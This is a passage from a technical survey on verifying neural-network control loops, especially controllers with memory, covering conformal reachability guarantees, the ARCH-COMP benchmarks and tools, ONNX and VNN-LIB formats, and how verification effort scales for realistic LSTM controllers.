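*Control of dynamical systems with neural networks* (2025) computes 90 per cent intervals for a neural-controlled system from 100 calibration trajectories and finds that most test trajectories lie well within them. *Learning Neural Network Safe Tracking Controllers from Backward Reachable Sets* (2025) uses closed-loop runs with random starting states and disturbances to check whether a controller reaches its goal and avoids unsafe states.

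The basic guarantee holds on average over possible calibration sets, so an unlucky set can give a tube that is too narrow. *Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees* (2026) adds a confidence level to account for this risk. In the simplest case, the analyst uses the largest score from n calibration runs as the radius. The chance that the tube covers less than 99 per cent of new runs is 0.99ⁿ, which falls below 1 per cent at 459 calibration runs. The basic guarantee of 99 per cent coverage needs only 99 calibration runs.

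Some methods combine conformal bounds with network verification. *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2025) estimates a high-probability bound on perception errors from data, then computes reachable sets for known plant equations. This is one way to bound errors in learned perception, but the reachability analysis would still have to handle any memory in the controller. According to the paper, purely statistical conformal prediction can solve the same problem.

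*Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) applies conformal bounds to a learned plant model and checks safety separately at each step. Its main result assumes that the bound holds with probability 1 − α for every starting state, but ordinary conformal prediction guarantees this only on average over starting states. A tube with 95 per cent coverage could miss every run from 5 per cent of starting states and contain every run from the rest.

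All these guarantees depend on where the calibration runs came from. The guarantee in *Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees* applies to the initial distribution and the policy that produced the data. If an engineer retrains the controller, the loop visits different states, so the old runs no longer have the right distribution. The engineer then needs new runs or a separate bound on the effect of the change.

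A policy with memory adds two conditions. The calibration runs must last as long as the period the guarantee covers, because ten-step runs of the counter policy, however many, would miss its push at step 11. The calibration runs must also start with realistic hidden states, not always with a blank one. Cutting one long flight into 1,000 short pieces gives realistic hidden states, but each piece starts with the hidden state and plant state left by the one before. The pieces are therefore not independent, and the ranking argument no longer applies.

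## What current tools accept, and how far verified loops are from deployed ones

Since 2019, the ARCH workshop on verifying physical systems under computer control has held a yearly competition for tools that check closed loops with neural controllers. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the eighth round and defines the controller as a feedforward network that receives the plant's state at fixed intervals and holds its action constant in between. None of the 12 benchmarks has a recurrent layer, an estimator or a stack of past readings.

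This assumption dates from the competition's first round. Manzanas Lopez, Musau and colleagues prepared the benchmark set for that round in *Closed-loop Systems with Neural Network Controllers*. They paired continuous-time plants with feedforward networks, partly because existing tools could handle them.

Four tools took part in 2026. CORA uses polynomial zonotopes, a curved generalisation of zonotopes. CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach describe the plant's motion with Taylor models, each made up of a polynomial and an interval that contains the remaining error. For the network, CROWN-Reach uses linear bounds and JuliaReach uses zonotopes. The fourth tool, immrax, bounds all runs by simulating one run of a larger system. It assumes that the controller acts continuously, so it analyses slightly different loops from the others.

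The table shows five of the benchmarks.

| Plant | Hidden units | Control period | Steps | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 5 layers of 20 | 0.1 s | 50 | all four tools, 0.1–3.2 s |
| Unicycle | 500 | 0.2 s | 50 | three tools, 7–11 s |
| Quadrotor | 3 layers of 64 | 0.1 s | 50 | CORA in 33 s, CROWN-Reach in 58 min |
| Spacecraft docking | 2 layers of 256 | 1 s | 40 | no proof |
| Cart-pole | not stated | 0.02 s | 500 | CORA in 227 s, from a smaller starting set |

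On the quadrotor, which has 12 state variables, CROWN-Reach had to split its starting set into 1,024 pieces, and JuliaReach succeeded only with a starting box one hundredth as wide. On the cart-pole, CORA's starting box was 40 per cent as wide as the original in each of four dimensions, or 2.6 per cent of the volume. Sasaki and colleagues suggest that the high control frequency causes the difficulty, because the tool's approximation gets looser each time the network and plant interact.

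The tools reached almost the same verdicts on the same benchmarks in 2026 as in 2025, although JuliaReach became several times faster on some of them. No controller has more than 1,000 neurons or 12 inputs, and all of them receive the exact state, without sensor noise. In the unicycle benchmark, acceleration has a disturbance of at most 0.0001, but JuliaReach models this disturbance as an unknown constant, so its analysis doesn't cover disturbances that change during the run.

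Marzari and colleagues call the lack of standard benchmarks for multi-step verification an open problem. The ARCH set partly fills that gap, but almost entirely for policies without memory.

### One benchmark with memory

The exception is VerticalCAS, a system that helps two aircraft avoid a collision. Every second it gives the pilot one of nine instructions, such as "do not climb", and its choice depends on the previous instruction. The benchmark uses nine small networks, one for each previous instruction, so the policy's memory has only nine possible values.

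CORA and JuliaReach don't normally accept even this, so both teams wrote custom algorithms for it. CROWN-Reach checks at every step that the same instruction has the highest score throughout the current set. When this holds, the memory has a single known value and adds no uncertainty.

The aircraft must stay more than 100 feet apart vertically for ten steps, whichever acceleration the pilot chooses from a short list. Some tools can't follow every choice efficiently, so the rules let them fix the pilot's behaviour so that the pilot always picks either the middle acceleration or the one that brings the aircraft closer together.

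The requirement covers four initial climb rates and does not hold for all of them. At −25.5 and −28.5, CORA and CROWN-Reach find violations even when the pilot always picks the middle acceleration. At −22.5, they prove safety for the middle choice but find a violation for the other choice, so a proof for the middle choice doesn't establish the original requirement.

Only the −19.5 case remains open. Both tools prove safety there for each of the two fixed choices of acceleration, but this isn't enough. The acceleration also affects which instruction comes next, so the most dangerous sequence might start with an acceleration that looks harmless.

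There are at most 3¹⁰ = 59,049 sequences of pilot choices. JuliaReach took 0.02 seconds for one ten-step proof, so checking every sequence at that speed would take about 20 minutes, provided the instruction stays unique at every step. This condition may be achievable, but the reported results do not prove that it holds.

### Which tools accept recurrent networks

NNV's *Supported Architectures & Layers* compares 14 verification tools and lists three, NNV, α,β-CROWN and StarV, as supporting recurrent networks. A separate row lists NNV and StarV as supporting closed loops, and α,β-CROWN as having only possible or partial support. But a tool that supports both features may not be able to handle a recurrent network inside a closed loop.

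NNV's tutorial *Recurrent Neural Networks* uses the same kind of open-loop test as Tran and colleagues, so the user has to supply the whole input sequence at the start. In a closed loop that sequence doesn't exist yet, because the second observation depends on the first action.

The closed-loop part of NNV accepts linear, nonlinear and hybrid plants (those that switch between modes of motion). The example controller in NNV's *Neural Network Control Systems* is a fully connected ReLU network. A user who wants a recurrent controller would have to connect the closed-loop part to NNV's support for recurrent networks and keep the hidden state linked to the plant state. Anyone using the LSTM layer should first test how it handles products, because the rule that Pal and Johnson printed for NNV's star sets contains errors.

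auto_LiRPA, the library on which α,β-CROWN is built, takes a more general approach. It computes bounds for any calculation written as a PyTorch graph (PyTorch is a widely used machine-learning library), as long as it has a bounding rule for each operation. An LSTM fits this description, and so does a discrete-time plant. An engineer can therefore write the policy, its memory and the plant as one graph and repeat it for as many steps as needed. For a missing operation, auto_LiRPA's *Custom Operators* explains how users can add their own bounding rule. The proof is then only as reliable as that rule.

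The next table summarises the support for each feature. "None described" means that the tool's competition entry mentions no recurrent networks.

| Tool | Plain recurrent layer | LSTM or GRU | Closed loop | Continuous-time plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NNV | yes | LSTM only | yes, with feedforward controllers | yes |
| auto_LiRPA and α,β-CROWN | yes | LSTM, and GRU if written as a graph | if the plant is in the graph | no |
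| StarV | yes | both | yes | unclear |
| Marabou | no | no | no | no |
| CORA | no | no | yes | yes |
| CROWN-Reach | none described | none described | yes | yes |
| immrax | none described | none described | yes | yes |
| JuliaReach | none described | none described | yes | yes |
| Hosseini and colleagues | yes | not tested | yes | no |

No row shows a gated controller in a closed loop with a continuous-time plant. CROWN-Reach may be the closest to handling one, because it accepts custom operations and uses auto_LiRPA for the network and a separate library for the plant. It would still need a way to carry the hidden state from one control step to the next.

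### File formats

Most verification tools read networks in the ONNX format, which can represent recurrent layers. ONNX's *LSTM* describes one operator that computes an entire LSTM layer, and ONNX's *RNN* describes a similar one for a plain recurrent layer. A verifier that can bound sigmoids and products separately must still be able to split this combined operator into its component operations.

These operators are designed for sequences that are already complete. The plain recurrent operator even has optional weights for reading a sequence backwards, which a controller can't use because it has no future readings. For a closed loop, it is more practical to export a single step of the policy, written in elementary operations:

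```
(o_t, h_{t−1}, c_{t−1})  →  (u_t, h_t, c_t)
```

This file describes a feedforward network whose hidden and cell states are ordinary inputs and outputs. The verifier therefore doesn't need a recurrent operator, but something outside the file has to pass those states on to the next step.

A second format, VNN-LIB, describes the question to be checked, for example by stating which inputs are possible and which outputs would be unsafe. Version 2.0 allows questions about several networks, each with several inputs and outputs. This should make it possible to describe a few steps of a loop with a simple plant by using one copy of the network per step and setting each copy's memory input equal to the previous copy's memory output. The standard also defines subsets of the language, so a tool need not accept every valid question.

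Version 2.0 also lets the user specify whether a verification query uses real numbers or floating-point numbers of a given precision. The choice matters more for a policy with memory, because rounding errors in the hidden state carry over to the next step.

Neither format describes a continuous-time plant or its control period. The competition distributes plants as program code and requirements as plain text. Sasaki and colleagues call for a standard format for closed loops.

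### Giving memory to a feedforward tool

A network that takes a stacked history as input needs no recurrent operator. *Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks using Star-Based Reachability Analysis* (Pal, Manzanas Lopez and Johnson, 2023) passes a whole window of readings to NNV as one star set, with a row for each sensor and a column for each time step. In its example, the window holds four sensors over four steps, and only one reading has an error, between −2 and 2, so the star needs one basis vector. If all the readings had independent errors, it would need 16.

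Their networks estimate a battery's charge and a turbine's remaining life, so the output doesn't affect later readings. In a control loop, successive windows share most of their readings. Building a new star for each window would lose track of which readings are shared, so the plant model should store them in a shift register. In NNV's *Control Systems*, the feedbackMap setting determines which plant outputs the controller receives. A discrete-time plant can include the register's slots among those outputs.

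Continuous-time tools have no obvious place for a value that changes only when the controller runs. An engineer can work around this by adding each memory value m to the plant as an extra state and giving the network an extra output v:

```
v  = (m_new − m) / Δ        computed once per control period Δ
ṁ  = v                      held constant until the next sample
```

After Δ seconds, m has changed by exactly m_new − m, so it equals m_new when the controller next reads it. For example, if m is 1, m_new is 0.5 and the period Δ is 0.1 seconds, then v is −5 and m falls to 0.5 by the next read. The same construction works for a register, a hidden state or an estimate.

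But the tool must preserve the link between m and v. Suppose m lies between −1 and 1 and m_new is always zero. Then v = −10m lies between −10 and 10. A tool that treats these ranges as independent would compute a range of −2 to 2 for m at the next sample, although m is then exactly zero. Unlike boxes, polynomial zonotopes and Taylor models can preserve such links. The construction also requires a controller that acts at fixed intervals, so it does not suit immrax.

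The missing tool support therefore looks like an engineering problem for plain recurrent policies and for policies that take a stacked history as input. Verifying an LSTM or GRU policy also requires a tool that can bound products of values computed inside the network.

### The memory in deployed controllers

Controllers on real machines use all three kinds of memory. In *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (2018), an LSTM controlled OpenAI's robot hand as it turned a block with its fingers. The policy received the fingertip positions and the block's position and orientation, and chose new joint targets about 12 times per second. Training varied properties such as friction and block size without giving the policy their values, so the policy had to adapt from experience during each run.

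*RMA* (Kumar, Fu and colleagues, 2021) uses two networks to control a four-legged robot. The first reads a stacked history of the last 50 states and actions, about half a second of motion, and summarises what they reveal about the ground and the robot's load. The second uses this summary to choose the joint targets. Each step contributes 30 state values and 12 actions, so the history contains 2,100 numbers. A proof would also have to model the networks' different rates, because the first runs about 10 times per second and the second about 100, so the second often acts on a slightly old summary.

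Miki, Lee and colleagues (2022) instead used a GRU in *Learning robust perceptive locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild*. The GRU combines the robot's sense of its own movement with a map of the terrain, and helps the robot cope when the map is wrong.

The racing drone in *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) estimates its state with a Kalman filter that combines camera-based motion tracking with detections of the race gates. A feedforward network with two layers of 128 units acts on this estimate 100 times per second. The network is smaller than some in the ARCH benchmarks, but everything before it is harder to verify because the estimate depends on learned image processing.

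Some control systems are trained with recurrent networks but don't use them when deployed. In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022) trained a controller for the fusion device TCV. The deployed controller was a feedforward network, which had to produce a new action 10,000 times per second. The LSTM was in the critic, which predicts future reward and is used only in training, so a verifier can ignore it.

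Transformers add another difficulty. Marzari and colleagues point out that attention, the mechanism transformers use to process a history, isn't piecewise linear, and that the length of the history can change.

### Steps, seconds and activations

Over ten steps, the lunar lander policy that Hosseini and colleagues verified has 640 recurrent ReLUs. For comparison, take an LSTM with 256 units that controls a machine 50 times per second for 10 seconds. Each LSTM unit has three sigmoid gates and two tanh functions, so the total is

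```
256 units × 5 activations × 500 steps = 640,000 activations
256 units × 3 products    × 500 steps = 384,000 products
```

The number of activations alone is 1,000 times larger. The next table compares this with other loops, counting only recurrent units for the policies with memory.

| Loop | Memory | Steps | Time covered | Activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two carts, Zhang and Xu | 12 units, including the plant model | 4 | 0.4 s | 48 |
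| Pendulum, Akintunde and colleagues | 16 units | 8 | 0.4 s | 128 |
| Lunar lander, Hosseini and colleagues | 64 units | 10 | 0.2 s | 640 |
| Quadrotor, Sasaki and colleagues | none | 50 | 5 s | 9,600 |
| Unicycle, Sasaki and colleagues | none | 50 | 10 s | 25,000 |
| Example LSTM | 256 units | 500 | 10 s | 640,000 |

Ten steps cover 0.2 seconds of the lander's flight, assuming the usual simulation rate of 50 steps per second. They would cover about 0.8 seconds of the robot hand's motion, 0.1 seconds of the drone's flight and one millisecond of the tokamak's operation. A drone flying at 20 metres per second would travel two metres in 0.1 seconds, much less than the distance between race gates.

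These counts are only a rough guide to difficulty, because stable ReLUs add nothing to the search and over-approximate methods can handle far more units than exact ones. The unicycle proof covers 25,000 activations in about ten seconds, but its starting set is small: 0.05 units wide in each position coordinate and 0.01 in speed and heading. A larger starting set would loosen the bounds on every activation.

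The certificates described earlier cover unlimited time but are limited in the plants and the number of dimensions they handle. Gu and colleagues' recurrent certificates mostly concern linear plants, and the observer-based certificate for a nonlinear quadrotor covers eight dimensions. In the example LSTM, the hidden and cell states alone add 512 dimensions.

### From the benchmark quadrotor to a realistic one

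CORA can already verify the quadrotor benchmark, which has a 12-variable nonlinear plant, over 50 steps. Suppose an engineer replaces the benchmark's controller with the 256-unit LSTM, which receives six position and angle readings but no velocities, and runs it 50 times per second for 10 seconds.

CORA and CROWN-Reach already handle the equations of a continuous-time plant, so the plant isn't the main obstacle. But those equations may not match the real aircraft, and even a small mismatch can change the result. In a cruise-control example in *NNV*, the tool used a linear model of the cars to prove that a neural controller keeps a safe distance when the lead car starts fast enough. Adding a small drag term to the model made every case unsafe.

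That term alone moves a car by only about half a metre in five seconds, so the safety margin must have been very small unless something else differed between the two tests. The researchers attribute the failures to training the controller on the linear model. A verifier can include a bound on the model error fairly easily, but finding a reliable bound requires measurements of the real machine.

Sensor noise adds six unknown values per step, or 3,000 over the whole flight. The augmented state has 12 plant variables and 512 memory values, so a zonotope would need 524 × 3,000, or about 1.6 million, numbers to store the effects of the noise. Any computer can handle the 13 or so megabytes this takes. However, noise also widens the input range of every gate, and the resulting loss of precision in the bounds is a computational problem.

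A fixed delay is mostly an engineering matter. If the three motor commands take effect two steps late, the model needs a register with six extra values. A variable delay is harder because there are up to 2⁵⁰⁰ schedules if each command can arrive one or two steps late. A verifier would have to cover many schedules with one larger set, which could cause false alarms.

Small timing differences can also change the verification result. Three tools verified the ARCH pendulum benchmark for a controller that acts every 0.05 seconds, but immrax found a violation when the same network acted continuously. A proof for one timing therefore shouldn't be used for another.

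The longer horizon makes the computation harder even when the policy has no memory. Suppose approximation error makes the computed set 1 per cent too wide at each step, and the loop does nothing to shrink it. The set is 1.6 times too wide after 50 steps and about 145 times too wide after 500. With 5 per cent per step, the factor after 500 steps is about 40 billion. The controller can counteract this growth if it pulls nearby runs together faster than the approximation widens the set.

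The gates make this much harder. Each LSTM step needs a separate enclosure for each of its 1,280 activations and 768 products. If every enclosure adds one coefficient to a zonotope, the set has more than a million coefficients by the end. Storing their effects on the 524 variables takes about 4.3 gigabytes, which is possible, but solving an optimisation problem of that size at every step would be very slow. Tools can merge coefficients to save memory and time, but this discards some of the relations that kept the set narrow.

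Splitting is unlikely to solve the problem. CROWN-Reach split the benchmark quadrotor's starting set into 1,024 pieces by dividing it along four dimensions. Splitting all 512 memory values is infeasible, because halving each range once would create 2⁵¹² pieces.

In robot hands and legged robots, forces also change abruptly when a finger or foot touches something, and a small difference in position can determine whether contact occurs. NNV can represent plants with several modes, but following every possible order of contacts creates many cases. None of the ARCH benchmarks includes contact.

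Training a controller on sets of states rather than individual states may make it easier to verify. One ARCH benchmark compares two controllers, one trained each way, for a robot that must drive around an obstacle. Both networks have two layers of 64 units. CORA took 412 seconds to verify the controller trained on individual states and 2.3 seconds to verify the one trained on sets, and JuliaReach could verify only the latter. Neither controller has memory. To train a recurrent policy this way, the sets would have to combine plant states with the hidden states that can occur with them, and training would have to keep the bounds tight from one step to the next.
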